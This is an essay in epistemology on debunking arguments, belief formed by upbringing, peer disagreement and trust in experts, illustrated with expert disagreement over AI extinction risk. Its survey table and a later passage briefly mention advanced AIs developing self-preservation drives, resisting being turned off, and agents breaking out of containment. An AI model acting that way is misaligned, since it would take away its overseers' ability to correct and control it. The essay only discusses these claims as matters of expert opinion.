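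The comparison with eyesight helps realists less than it seems to, because people can use their senses to find faults in their senses. A straight stick looks bent in water, but a person can run a hand along it and feel that it is straight. The pill-taker's reasoning could never have exposed a fault, since someone who had taken the other pill could have reasoned in the same way and concluded that Napoleon won. Darwin remarked that if people had evolved to be like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among those females could likewise assume that the duty was real and conclude that evolution had led them to a true belief.

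Moral reflection is an intermediate case between the stick and the pill. It can reveal errors, since people have used some of their values to reject others, including the tendency to treat outsiders worse. But the values they used to make these corrections also have an evolutionary history. Realists are therefore entitled to begin from their moral assumptions, as everyone is, but should not expect those assumptions to persuade somebody whose values evolved differently.

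### How far the argument spreads

Debunkers usually want to discredit some beliefs and keep others, but it is hard to limit a debunking argument to its intended targets. Kahane uses Joshua Greene and Peter Singer as an example. Most people think it worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others than to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Greene and Singer trace this judgment to an aversion to violence at close quarters, which evolved long before anyone could kill at a distance. They see this explanation as support for utilitarianism, on which everyone's interests count equally.

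But evolution also explains why we care about other people at all. Kahane imagines a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard is nothing special, and that if he should count the grass there, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in his backyard is pointless, so is counting all of it. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for those close to us, it is hard to see how a utilitarian could justify concern for everybody by extending it.

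Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, has taken the argument much further. He claims that if unguided natural selection shaped our minds, we have reason to doubt all our beliefs. These include the belief in unguided natural selection, which therefore undermines itself. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, a defence of Street, Katia Vavova likewise argues that evolutionary debunking can work only if it leads to scepticism about everything.

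Kahane has part of an answer, since he accepts the widely held view that any evolutionary explanation of our senses has to mention that they are reliable about things like cliffs and predators. Evolution can therefore be on track for beliefs about cliffs and off track for beliefs about values. This answer gives less support to abstract beliefs, including the debunker's own principle that people should abandon beliefs with off-track causes. That principle is a claim about what people ought to believe, so evolution may have shaped it too, and its truth has no causal effects. Srinivasan warns that debunkers risk refuting themselves in this way.

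A less ambitious argument can avoid the problem. Kahane says that if evolution explains only some of our value judgements, and we can roughly gauge how much it influenced each, we should lower our confidence in proportion and need not become sceptics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you learn that your belief about Waterloo is equally likely to have come from a pill or a good schoolbook. If a credence of 0.98 would be right for the schoolbook and 0.5 for the pill, your credence should be 0.74, halfway between them.

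### Whether origins add anything

Roger White doubts that a belief's origins have any special power to undermine it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of his belief that Tom's baby is a boy. A memory largely sustains this belief and is also his reason for holding it. So "you believe that because of such and such" may be a criticism or a good defence. White argues that when it is a criticism, the origin adds nothing to ordinary evidence that the believer is unreliable or that others disagree.

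The Napoleon pill fits this account quite well. Suppose nobody had mentioned a pill, and you had learned only that half the people who feel as sure as you do about Waterloo believe that Napoleon won. You would have nearly the same reason to stop being sure, without any story about causes. The historian who checks the archives makes the point from the other side, since a pill from her has a very odd origin and does no harm. In both cases what matters is how often beliefs of that kind turn out true. (People who worry that they would have believed otherwise if raised elsewhere are moving from origins to disagreement in much the same way.)

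Even if White is right about this, debunking arguments can still be useful. We can often judge reliability from a track record, as patients can with a doctor's diagnoses. But nobody has a neutral list of moral truths to check people's moral beliefs against, and there is no track record for events that have never happened. On these subjects, the history of a belief may be the best available evidence of reliability. White's argument does support Klement's point that an embarrassing origin matters only if it makes error likely.

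### What counts as independent support

In the final case, the pill-taker has her schoolbooks back, and McBrayer thinks this puts her in quite a different position. On his account, learning what caused a belief can undercut it only if the cause is also the believer's evidence. The driver's evidence was the gauge reading, so learning of the snapped wire undercuts her belief. The pill-taker now relies on the books, which are evidence the pill did not supply. McBrayer would say that if the pill has no connection with truth or falsehood, finding out about it should make no difference to her.

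Whether a belief's cause undermines it depends largely on whether that cause is separate from the evidence for the belief. In one of McBrayer's examples, a person believes that incest is wrong because her mother taught her so, but her evidence is that it seems wrong when she thinks about it. McBrayer stipulates that the mother's teaching did not supply this evidence. In real life it probably would have, since children brought up to find something wrong usually continue to find it wrong. Kahane is stricter and discounts a supporting principle if people came to believe it through intuitions the critic has already discredited, whether or not they cite those intuitions as reasons.

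Both are right about some cases, depending on how the off-track cause affected the person's judgement of the evidence. If the pill only made you curious about Waterloo, and you then read the despatches and memoirs as anyone else would, your reading counts in full. But if the pill makes every account of a French defeat seem sober and every other account seem cranky, you would have finished convinced of the defeat whatever the books contained, so your reading adds no support for the belief. Someone else could settle which case you are in by reading the same books without having taken the pill.

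### A checklist for debunkers

A critic who wants to lower confidence in a belief by pointing to its causes has to establish the following.

1. The story about the causes is true, or at least much more likely than the story on which the believer was responding to the facts.
2. The cause explains why people hold the belief now, and left no room for good reasons. It is not enough that it first drew their attention to the subject.
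3. The process is off-track for this subject. The critic should say which test the belief fails, and check that the test would not also condemn arithmetic, weather forecasts or the belief that we have hands.
4. The believer's other evidence does not make up for the loss. If the critic says that the same cause distorted how people judged that evidence, this is a further causal claim and needs its own support.
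5. The argument does not discredit the critic's own view, or the principles that the critic used to make it.
6. The conclusion is no stronger than the premises allow. The belief loses support in proportion to how much of it the suspect process explains, and only an anti-reliable process or separate evidence would count against the claim itself.

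## The worry that one would believe otherwise if raised elsewhere

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that the causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The churchman knows only that he could easily have been just as sure of something else. He has not taken a pill that gave him his belief, and nobody has shown that a London upbringing distorts people's judgement.

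The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed the same thing about himself. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from sentences whose truth also depends on the world ("some bachelors live in London"). He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine attacked it, tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova (2016) reports in *Irrelevant Influences* that Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

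The worry amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Contingency. You believe a claim, but if you had grown up or studied elsewhere you would have denied it on the same evidence.
2. Irrelevance. Where you grew up or studied has no bearing on whether the claim is true.
3. Parity. If you set aside the claim and your arguments for it, you have no reason to think your background a better guide to it than the other one.
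4. Luck. Someone with no such reason should not be confident of having landed on the right side.

The conclusion is that you should not be confident in the claim. Mill's example does not quite satisfy the contingency premise, because a man who grew up in Peking would have read different books and so had different evidence. Philosophers keep returning to Cohen's example because it does satisfy the premise.

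Most of the dispute is about the luck premise. If it holds without restriction, hardly anyone is entitled to be confident about religion, politics or morality. Ronald Dworkin rejected it outright. He thought that if your evidence is good, you can "count it as a piece of luck" that your upbringing led you to see it. Vavova replies that on this view you could dismiss even the news that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine.

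### A reason to suspect a mistake

Vavova keeps part of the luck premise. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill old people. The experimenters then tell you that half the subjects saw a video with hidden cues that made them find the data compelling whatever it showed. They will not tell you which half you were in.

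Invented numbers show how much this should matter. Suppose you began with a credence of 0.5, and a reader who saw no cues finds such data compelling 80 per cent of the time if the therapy works and 20 per cent of the time if it does not. Without the letter, your credence should be 0.8. After the letter it should be 0.6, because there was an even chance that you would have been convinced whether or not the therapy worked. You could not reject the lower figure by arguing that the therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the lucky half.

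You always knew that a mistake was possible, but the letter gives you reason to think that one is likely. Vavova builds her principle on this difference. On her view, you must revise your confidence in a claim, as far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that the reason does not rely on the claim itself or on your arguments for it. Her principle is weaker than the luck premise, which requires revision merely because you lack a reason to trust yourself. Nobody has an independent reason to think they are not a brain in a vat, so the luck premise leads to general scepticism, while Vavova's principle does not.

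Her principle still goes against Cohen. He thought Harvard and Oxford equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. If there is a fact about the distinction, one of two equally good schools was leading its students into error, and he had no independent grounds for thinking it was the other one. He would have escaped if he had known, say, that Quine was very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, so that Harvard students were more likely to fall under a teacher's spell. (Vavova does not claim that this is how things were.)

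### When the evidence allows two answers

Cohen's difficulty depends on someone having made a mistake in reasoning. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) argues that no one need have made one. She defends permissivism, the view that people can sometimes respond to the same evidence in more than one rational way. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to call most of them irrational. It also seems unlikely that there is an exact number of black ravens, such as 28, that you must see before you can rationally believe that all ravens are black. On her account, rational people can have different standards for weighing evidence, and each expects their own standards to lead to the truth.

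Schoenfield then considers someone who grew up in a religious community, finds the arguments for God convincing, and learns that she would have found them unconvincing if she had grown up elsewhere. If both responses are rational, either community would have given her a rational belief, and the only remaining worry is that her belief might be false. Schoenfield argues that this worry would arise even without a community's influence. She imagines a perfectly rational man alone in a cave who weighs the same arguments and comes to believe in God. He knew beforehand that the evidence permitted either conclusion, so he had no reason to expect that he would reach the true one. If that were enough to make him give up his belief, nobody could ever hold a belief in a permissive case. A permissivist therefore has to reject the luck premise in such cases, and may keep the belief.

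A critic could reply that the man in the cave should be agnostic, in which case the example counts against permissivism. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, also argues that the choice between two permitted beliefs remains arbitrary even when believers appeal to their own standards. Schoenfield points out an odd feature of her position. She would refuse a pill that gave her different but equally rational standards, since she trusts the ones she has, but if she found out that she had already taken it, she would see no reason to worry.

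Her defence does not clearly cover Cohen either. The beliefs people form early in life shape much of what they think later, and so tend to fit with their other beliefs. Cohen formed his belief at graduate school, and it may conflict with standards he already had. If it does, it is irrational by those standards.

### Breaking your own rules

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues that the whole question depends on that kind of conflict. He tells Cohen's story in two versions. In the first, Harvard and Oxford teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each defer too much to the local experts. The scholar is then like a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia. Hypoxia impairs judgement but leaves the pilot feeling confident, so she should doubt her calculation even if it is right. In the second,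 each school teaches different standards and its students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks this scholar has no special reason for doubt and may regard himself as lucky to have gone to Oxford.

Elga admits that this is unsettling. The scholar can reason that one school must have taught the wrong standards, that he had at least an even chance of going there, and that he has no independent reason, and therefore no good reason, to think he was lucky. Elga replies that this last inference would equally defeat confidence in any outlook that seems fine from the inside. He also argues that people must sometimes be able to say that they got lucky. Suppose Jill's parents tossed a coin to decide whether to give her, as a baby, a treatment that would change how strong arguments for God seem to her. The treatment also affects what she concludes after hearing about it, so her eventual opinion depends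 on the toss. If no reasonable person could hold such an opinion while knowing where it came from, Jill could never reasonably believe that the toss had happened, even after watching a film of it, which Elga finds absurd.

Vavova's principle is the better guide to the scholar who perfectly applies Oxford's standards. An even chance of having learned the wrong standards on one question is much more like the experimenters' letter than like the bare possibility of being a brain in a vat. Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, raises a different objection. Believing that God tossed coins to choose your standards from many consistent sets is much more troubling than believing that he kindly chose the correct ones, even though you have no independent proof of your standards in either case. Schechter thinks this is because the coins leave you with no explanation of why you would be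 right. Being reliable by accident would be a striking coincidence, and by ordinary standards of reasoning, we should be wary of theories that rely on such coincidences. He adds that if Elga is right, arguments such as Street's against moral realism have no force at all.

### Whether the worry is only about disagreement

Cohen's worry about Oxford may really be a worry that clever people at Harvard think he is wrong. Disagreement alone can be a reason for doubt. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you remember the family piano in the living room and then learn that your sister, a generally intelligent person, remembers it in the den. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, holds that if learning about an arbitrary influence ever defeats a belief, it does so because of disagreement. White had suggested much the same.

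One objection is that the worry can arise even when nobody disagrees. Suppose that Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen had good reason to think that any it admitted would reject the distinction. He would still have reason to doubt his belief. Mogensen calls such disagreement "arbitrarily absent", because the critics are missing only by accident, and Vavova agrees with him that it can be evidence of error.

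Vavova does not accept that the whole problem reduces to disagreement. A dictator who has brainwashed everyone has no critics, but his subjects would still have reason to doubt their beliefs if they found out. Evolution might have shaped human judgement badly even if the only alternative to us were slugs, which have no views to conflict with ours. She treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence of error. This handles the dictator more simply than an appeal to disagreement alone, though in Cohen's case both kinds are present and it makes little difference which we blame.

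Mogensen therefore does not have to reject any of the four premises. He claims that contingency matters only as a sign that able people disagree, or would disagree if they existed.

### A forum and a department

Nadia and Tom are equally intelligent and careful. At nineteen, Nadia followed a friend's link to a rationalist forum, and she now has a credence of 0.3 that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. Tom won a scholarship to an AI ethics department and has a credence of 0.01 in the same claim. Each knows that they would probably hold the other's view if Nadia had received the scholarship and Tom the link. Suppose for now that they have read all the same things.

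On Vavova's principle, they should leave the arguments about extinction aside and compare the forum with the department as places to learn how to judge such questions. Nadia cannot count it in the forum's favour that its members noticed the danger. She could point out, if true, that they have predicted other things more accurately or are freer to contradict a senior figure. Forum members revere their founder, Yudkowsky, but Tom depends on his professors for references. If neither finds an advantage, both have reason to suspect they are mistaken and should move towards each other's view, though Vavova offers no formula for how far.

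Schoenfield's defence would let both Nadia and Tom stand firm if the case is permissive. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of the field, offers some support for thinking it is. It describes a threat without precedent and no standard method for calculating p(doom), so each estimate reflects one person's judgement of such things as timelines and the difficulty of alignment. But the lack of an agreed method might equally mean that everyone should be much less sure. The estimates also vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a range from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). It is easier to believe that 0.05 and 0.2 are both reasonable responses to the same evidence than that 0 and 0.99 are. And because Nadia and Tom learned their ways of thinking as adults, Schoenfield would be less certain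 about them than about people raised in a religion.

Elga thinks it matters how the forum influenced Nadia and how the department influenced Tom. If the forum taught Nadia to put numbers on events that have never happened, and the department taught Tom to distrust such numbers, they have different standards and neither needs to back down. But if Nadia accepts a weak step in an argument because Yudkowsky made it, or Tom dismisses a strong one because his colleagues would laugh, they are violating their own standards. Both are probably happening, and as with hypoxia, they would find it hard to tell by introspection.

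On Elga's view, the more thoroughly a group remakes a recruit's standards, the less reason she has to doubt what it taught her. Schoenfield's view similarly protects the beliefs that people absorbed earliest. Even Vavova exempts a person whose every belief rests on the disputed one, since he would have nothing left with which to assess it. All three views call for the least doubt where the influence went deepest, which is hard to accept if the influence was a sect. Schechter's demand for an explanation does better, because Nadia can always ask why a forum that she found by accident should have been right about AI.

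If Mogensen is right, Nadia and Tom should ask how many able people disagree with them and how independently those people reached their views. People's backgrounds matter here because they affect how many independent opinions there are to count. A thousand forum members who learned the case from one another don't provide a thousand independent opinions, and neither do the members of Tom's department, just as the villagers who all heard about the fireball in the same pub aren't separate witnesses.

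Srinivasan suspects that many people who argue from contingency are making an ethical complaint, because they find it arrogant to think one's own group got it right. If so, she suggests, they should object to how people treat those who disagree with them, not to the beliefs themselves. Tom may well find the forum arrogant, but that does not bear on whether 0.3 is too high.

### Who has heard the arguments

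In real life, Nadia and Tom would not have read the same things, so their case would be closer to Mill's than to Cohen's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts how well they knew certain ideas and what they thought of the risks. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. The table gives each group's average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

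| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

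The groups differ widely on whether people overstate the risks but only slightly on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought people overstate those risks.

Many respondents did not know the arguments. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and among academics the share was 70 per cent. (Field's abstract gives the figure for those who had heard of it at all as only 21 per cent, which is inconsistent with these results.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, and 2 per cent with logistic regression, a basic statistical technique. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety ideas.

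Field's sample supports only tentative conclusions. Nine in ten of the people he contacted did not reply, and those who care about AI safety may have been more likely to. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field lists as his own affiliation. There were very few of them, probably seven for the statements in the table, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh. Field also cites an earlier and much larger survey of NeurIPS authors by the group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 per cent put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. Worry was therefore common among researchers who had not been recruited through a rationalist forum.

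### Learning and self-selection

Field concludes that unfamiliarity with AI safety appears to influence how people assess the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites him and goes slightly further, attributing experts' disagreement partly to their exposure to the key considerations. The survey figures alone do not establish this.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 experts know the arguments well, and that 160 of them (80 per cent) are worried about extinction, compared with 320 of the other 800 (40 per cent). Either of two histories could produce these figures. In the first, people come across the arguments by chance, 80 of the 200 would have worried anyway, and the arguments convinced 80 more. In the second, the arguments have never changed anyone's mind. Instead, 480 experts were worried from the start, and 160 of them sought out the arguments, as did only 40 of the 520 who weren't worried. In the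 first case, if the arguments are good, the unworried majority is missing evidence. In the second, the worried experts' familiarity with the arguments shows only where their interests lay.

A sceptic could also use Field's results to argue the other way. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so perhaps they worry because they don't know how the systems work. That inference has the same weakness, since people interested in future superintelligence may spend less time on present-day engineering.

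To separate learning from self-selection, a researcher has to assign what people read. Field did this on a small scale in his survey. Software randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages, including a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction, and participants rated the same statements before and after reading. But 111 people across four passages is about 28 for each, too few to detect anything except a large effect, and one sitting is a poor substitute for years on a forum. Even a large effect would show only that the passage was persuasive, and a vivid passage can persuade people of things that are false. Field chose one of the four, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, because it was vivid and emotionally resonant.

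Whatever explains the correlation, many experts have not weighed the arguments they reject, and some people worried about AI risk know less about current systems than their critics do. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in unclear cases, learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief gives a person a practical reason to inquire further, even if it doesn't defeat the belief. For Nadia, that would mean working through the department's reading list and taking a course in machine learning. Tom would have to read Carlsmith and decide which of the six premises he rejects.

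## Whether judging an argument on its merits makes its source irrelevant

Suppose Tom has now read Carlsmith and decided which of the six premises he accepts. A defender of AI safety may tell him that he can ignore the rationalists, since he has the argument in front of him and it is good or bad whoever wrote it. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky 2007) gives a careful version of this reply and states the conditions it requires.

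One piece of evidence screens off another when, once you know the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. For a claim H, the defender is saying that

P(H | argument, source) = P(H | argument)

The left side is the probability of H for someone who knows both the argument and who made it. The right side is the probability for someone who knows only the argument.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning whether it is night does not change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

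He thinks expert opinion works in the same way. True claims tend to have evidence for them, and experts see the evidence and come to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good evidence exists, and someone who already has all the evidence learns nothing more from the belief. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks, and a listener gives the geologist's statement a credence of 0.9 and the delinquent's 0.1. Once both present equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage. But someone who already knows what the geologist thinks still gains a lot from hearing the reasons.

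### A candid source and an advocate

A reader has a credence of 0.3 in a claim and then hears a persuasive case for it. A candid source would make such a case with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so hearing it from that source should raise her credence to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. An advocate would make one with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false, so hearing the same words from him should raise it only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or about 0.33.

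So far she knows only that the case is persuasive. Suppose she can also find out whether it holds up, meaning that its premises are true, its steps follow and it leaves out nothing relevant. Even a false claim sometimes has a case that holds up, because evidence can mislead, so let such a case exist with a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The candid source speaks only when there is one. When there is one, the advocate manages to present it persuasively five times in six, and when there is none he produces a persuasive imitation four times in six. (These figures give the 0.8 and 0.7 above.)

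If the advocate's case holds up when she checks it, her credence should be 0.63, just as if the candid source had made it. The advocate's five in six is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out of the calculation. If the case turns out to be an imitation, her credence should fall to about 0.10, below where she started, because he would not have needed an imitation if he had had a sound case. Her earlier 0.33, which relied on what she knew about the source in place of checking, was an average of these two figures, weighted by how often his persuasive cases hold up, about 43 per cent of the time.

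Most readers can check part of a case. The table gives the credence a reader should have after a case passes her inspection, depending on how many imitations she would fail to notice.

| Imitations she would miss | Case from the advocate | Case from the candid source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| One in ten | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Half | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Judging an argument on its merits makes its source completely irrelevant only in the top row. In the other rows, the better the reader can tell a good case from a bad one, the less the source matters.

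### What checking leaves out

Yudkowsky's listener has to know enough to understand the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". The speaker also has to have given his best argument and everything he relied on. A commenter on the essay objected that people rarely meet these conditions, and that the arguments a person presents are often only a small part of what convinced him. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people still tend to defer too much when they can partly judge the arguments themselves. In another comment he gave global warming as an example of where not to follow his advice. So many observations bear on it, he wrote, that someone who tries to check them all will do even worse than someone who tries to decide which authority to trust.

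His essay also concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that nobody can make up for this by listening to the evidence a lesser authority did consider. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. He adds that "algebra trumps authority", which is why he has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

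A case can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a test favours a claim 60 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false. A candid researcher runs the test three times and gets three favourable results. Each result multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.3 should raise it to about 0.59. An advocate keeps running the test until he has three favourable results, and reports only those. He would eventually have got them whether or not the claim was true, so the reader should stay at 0.3. She could confirm all three results in his laboratory and still not know how he chose them, which she can learn only by finding out about him.

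An argument can leave out objections without anyone intending it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the idea of a fast take-off, in which AI would go from modest to vastly superhuman abilities in a very short time. The post argues that being very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s would have been unreasonable, because proponents had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower take-off. It adds that a number of readers became much more sympathetic to the slower view when people later published such arguments, though it does not claim that there is now a consensus against fast take-offs. Someone who read the case for a fast take-off in 2005 might have checked every step and found no mistake, but to guess how much was missing, she would have needed to know how hard its proponents had looked for objections.

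### Readers who doubt their own judgement

The bottom row of the table describes a reader who cannot tell good cases from bad ones at all. Scott Alexander says in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that he is such a reader on ancient history. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote that history to fit his own theories, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible on the subject, and now accepts what professors of archaeology say.

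Alexander argues that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of its truth, and he should keep the credence he had before he heard it (0.3 in the earlier example). He does this only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, but he thinks following arguments wherever they lead is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone, nearly all the time. He says people who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but are also the only people who can notice that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

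A reader who is tired of clever arguments about AI could adopt Alexander's policy of refusing to be moved by them. The policy worked for him because he could fall back on settled professional opinion. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI range from zero to almost one, so a reader who declines to judge the arguments still has to choose whom to believe. She could instead keep her earlier credence, but that has an origin too, and it may depend on the people around her. Alexander himself points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird.

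Competent readers also have reason to doubt themselves at times. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture while working alone. The proof is sound, she sees that it is, and she is practically certain of the result. She then shows it to several colleagues, who each study it carefully and independently and tell her that it is unsound. Kelly says that she should become less confident, because although the colleagues are wrong, she has no independent way to be certain that the mistake is theirs. Their verdicts are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she has judged her other evidence. Learning that you were drunk when you worked something out is evidence of the same kind.

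So even for a reader able to follow an argument, facts about who accepts it are still relevant, because they bear on whether she has followed it correctly. But Kelly also rejects the view that only the distribution of opinion counts. Someone who has a proof and recognises it as one has very strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to see that it works weakens that evidence only slightly. If enough able people independently disagree with her, though, their verdicts can outweigh almost any other evidence. Kelly calls his position the total evidence view, because both the argument and other people's opinions of it count, and neither always prevails.

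Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines a principle that would make origins matter far more. He takes the notion of screening from Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective who dusts for fingerprints to find out whether a suspect was at the scene of a crime. Once the detective knows that she was there, the fingerprints are no further evidence of her guilt. According to the principle, your judgement screens your evidence in the same way, so once you have judged what the evidence shows, the judgement replaces it. A woman who worked through Carlsmith's argument and found it convincing would then have only one fact to go on, that someone like her found it convincing. If she had spent ten years on a rationalist forum, a critic could dismiss her whole case by pointing that out.

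Weatherson rejects the principle that your judgement about evidence replaces the evidence itself. He thinks several prominent theories need it, including Elga's view that you should give an equally reliable person's opinion the same weight as your own. But if your judgement replaces the evidence, then your judgement about what that judgement shows should replace it, and so on until you have no evidence left. The principle also gives strange results in simple cases. Suppose two people know that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, but one thinks it holds four pieces of fruit and the other thinks five. The first has evidence that settles the question, and it would be odd for him to put it aside and consider only that they disagree.

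Weatherson's medical cases are more difficult. A hospital doctor prescribes a drug and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. David Christensen thinks the doctor should become less confident in the prescription. Weatherson suggests that if the symptoms really do support the dose, the doctor should go on believing that it is right, but his duty of care forbids him to act on that belief until someone has checked it. This is hard to accept, because we normally assume that a doctor who asks for a second opinion is not completely sure. Weatherson's example of Helen is more convincing. She has been on duty for 12 hours, and doctors at that stage are usually too cautious. She thinks a drug would probably help her patient, but there is a realistic chance that it would do harm, and a test would settle the matter. If she had only her judgement to go on, she should correct for the usual excess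 of caution and prescribe at once. But the possible harm is part of her medical evidence, and learning that tired doctors are too cautious does not remove it, so she should still run the test.

Kelly's view fits both doctors. Being tired gives the first a reason to be less sure, but the symptoms are still relevant, and Helen still has to consider the harm the drug could do. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI risk convincing should lose some confidence in her assessment if she then learns that her reading group applauds every argument for doom. She still has the argument, and can go through it again with someone outside the group.

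### Choosing between experts

A reader who cannot judge an argument may still be able to judge the people who disagree about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one expert over another. He distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can know, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use instead: how the experts argue, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

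Novices can learn something from a debate even if they cannot judge the premises. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point her opponent makes and he answers none of hers, this is a sign, though not proof, that she knows more. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, because people can be coached in them.

Numbers are only useful if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and shows that the followers' agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. This is also true of a follower who sometimes dissents. If she goes along with the guru 80 per cent of the time when he is right and 80 per cent of the time when he is wrong, her agreement is no evidence that he is right. For a second opinion to count, the second person has to be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right:

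P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

The villagers who heard about the fireball in the same pub fail this test. But Y can pass it even if she heard the idea from X, because she may have thought of objections that X never considered and found answers to them. An AI researcher who first met the case for extinction in Yudkowsky's essays and then tried hard to refute it is a partly independent witness. To show that a hundred researchers count as one opinion, a critic has to trace their views to those essays and also show that they would have agreed whether or not the essays were right.

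Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of people who hold a view is often a bad idea, but he denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A simple case supports Coady. If a follower compared several gurus and chose one because the others had made mistakes, her choice is some evidence in his favour, even though she now repeats everything he says.

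Experts' interests are often the easiest kind of evidence for a novice to find. Goldman cites a review of research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect, because the experts she might consult share it.

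Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge a statement when it is made can sometimes check it later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who predicted it correctly. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction in this way. But people who argue about AI also make predictions about the next few years, such as whether AI agents will break out of the environments meant to contain them, and a reader with no technical training can check those.

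### How people weigh sources

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) tested whether people combine arguments and sources as probability theory recommends. Its two experiments varied both the strength of an argument and the reliability of the person who gave it. On a Bayesian account the two should multiply, so a reliable source should help a strong argument much more than a weak one. The participants' ratings followed this pattern.

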